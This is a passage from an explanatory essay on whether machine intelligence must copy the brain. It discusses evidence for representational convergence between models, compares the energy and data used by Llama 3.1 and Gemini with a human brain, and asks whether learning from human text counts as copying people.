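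Others think that part of this evidence is an artefact. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 scores will be fairly high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrects for this by measuring the scores that appear when the inputs are shuffled so that no real correspondence remains. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rising trend then largely disappeared for measures of overall structure but survived for nearest neighbours. Better models increasingly agree that a wolf is close to a dog, but not on how far apart the two animals are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself may have removed the trend in overall structure,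 so whether that trend is real is still an open question.

The architecture may also produce some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 respectively on one common measure. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models processed their input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. But AlKhamissi and colleagues had rejected the same measure for comparing models with brains, because it gave random text about the same score as real sentences. The untrained models' high score may therefore be due more to the measure than to any real similarity between them.

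*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even firm evidence of convergence wouldn't prove that the networks had discovered the structure of reality, since models trained on similar data may share its accidental patterns. Such evidence also wouldn't support the claim that engineers must copy the brain. If good learners develop brain-like representations whatever their design, engineers will get them from training without a brain scan. If good learners develop different representations, brain-like ones aren't necessary.

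### Energy and training data

The brain runs on 20 watts, and a child learns to talk from far less language than a machine needs. The size of these gaps in energy and data depends on what one counts.

| | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for learning | 3.5 megawatt-hours, for a brain over 20 years | 21,600 megawatt-hours, for the chips that trained Llama 3.1 |
| Energy for use | 20 watt-hours, for a brain during an hour of thought | 0.24 watt-hours, for a typical text request to Gemini |
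| Words | Up to 100 million, heard by the age of 13 | About 11 trillion, in Llama 3.1's training text |
| Raw data | About 10¹⁴ bytes, through the eyes by the age of four | About 6 × 10¹³ bytes, for the same text |

The figures for Llama 3.1 are calculated from Meta's 2024 description of its largest version. Training took 30.84 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts a chip, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The energy figure leaves out cooling and earlier experiments, and companies have published little about the training of newer models. Google measured the energy used by Gemini requests in 2025, including cooling and idle machines but not training. The limit of 100 million words comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on as much language as a child hears. LeCun's estimate for the eyes assumes two million bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours.

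By these figures, training Llama 3.1 took about 6,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. But unlike a trained person, a trained model can be copied and run on any number of computers. If it gives 100 billion answers, the energy used in training comes to about 0.2 watt-hours per answer. A typical Gemini request uses as much energy as a brain does in 43 seconds, or a whole resting body in about nine, so machines are not obviously less efficient for short answers. Reasoning models that work on a problem for hours use far more.

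Much of the energy gap comes from hardware. Computers use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and processor, whereas a synapse stores its strength where it is used. The difference makes machines more expensive to run, but it doesn't prevent them from doing the same tasks.

Llama 3.1 trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a child hears. Vision can't be the whole explanation for how children learn from so few words, because blind children also learn to talk. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as the model did from text, but successive moments of vision are highly repetitive. Children also have an evolved brain, and they can act on the world and ask questions.

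This suggests that people have a better inductive bias for learning language, or a better learning method, than today's models. If a model can reach the same ability by reading more, the feature it lacks reduces the data needed but isn't necessary for the ability. Entries in the BabyLM challenge have learned much of English grammar from 100 million words or fewer, so part of the gap concerns knowledge of the world rather than language itself. By Chollet's definition, though, needing more data to learn the same thing is itself a lack of intelligence.

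Needing more data than a person does can also limit what a machine can learn. Nobody has trillions of examples of repairing old boilers or treating a rare disease, so a machine that needs that many may never become good at these jobs. Engineers could respond with simulated practice, knowledge carried over from other tasks, or a better learning method, which might or might not come from studying brains. The gap in data would be evidence that machines lack a necessary biological ingredient only if all of these failed.

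### Learning from human writing

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so one could object that they copy human intelligence indirectly, even if their design doesn't copy the brain. If so, their success doesn't show that a machine can be intelligent without copying people.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that language models pick up abilities that researchers had considered prerequisites for learning language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The models have almost none of these abilities before training. *Language and Thought* (2025) suggests that language itself may encode many of the abstractions that people use, including the division of the world into objects, agents and causes. If so, a machine that learns a language can also learn some of the thinking that each generation has left in it. The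 same work warns against concluding that people also acquire these abstractions from language, since they doubtless learn many of them without it.

However, this kind of copying is very different from the kind that Landgrebe and Smith consider necessary. Text records very little of what its writers' neurons did, so a model trained on it is at most a simulation of human writers, not an emulation. Its builders needed no brain scan or mathematical model of the nervous system. If learning from human text counts as copying the brain, the claim that AGI requires copying the brain no longer gives any reason to think that AGI is impossible or must wait for better imaging.

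People also depend on the work of other people's brains. Hardly anyone would discover calculus alone, and we don't think less of a student's intelligence because she learned it from a textbook. The test of her intelligence is whether she can use calculus on problems the book doesn't cover, and the same test applies to machines.

A few systems have learned with few or no human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, and surpassed the best existing programs. Games are narrow, but a similar method is now part of how language models are trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which was rewarded for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions and was given no human examples of how to reason. Its accuracy on a competition for talented high-school mathematicians rose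 from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so it doesn't show what a machine could do without any. No one has yet built a broadly capable system that learned nothing from people, so we can't yet tell how much of today's machine intelligence depends on what it learned from them.
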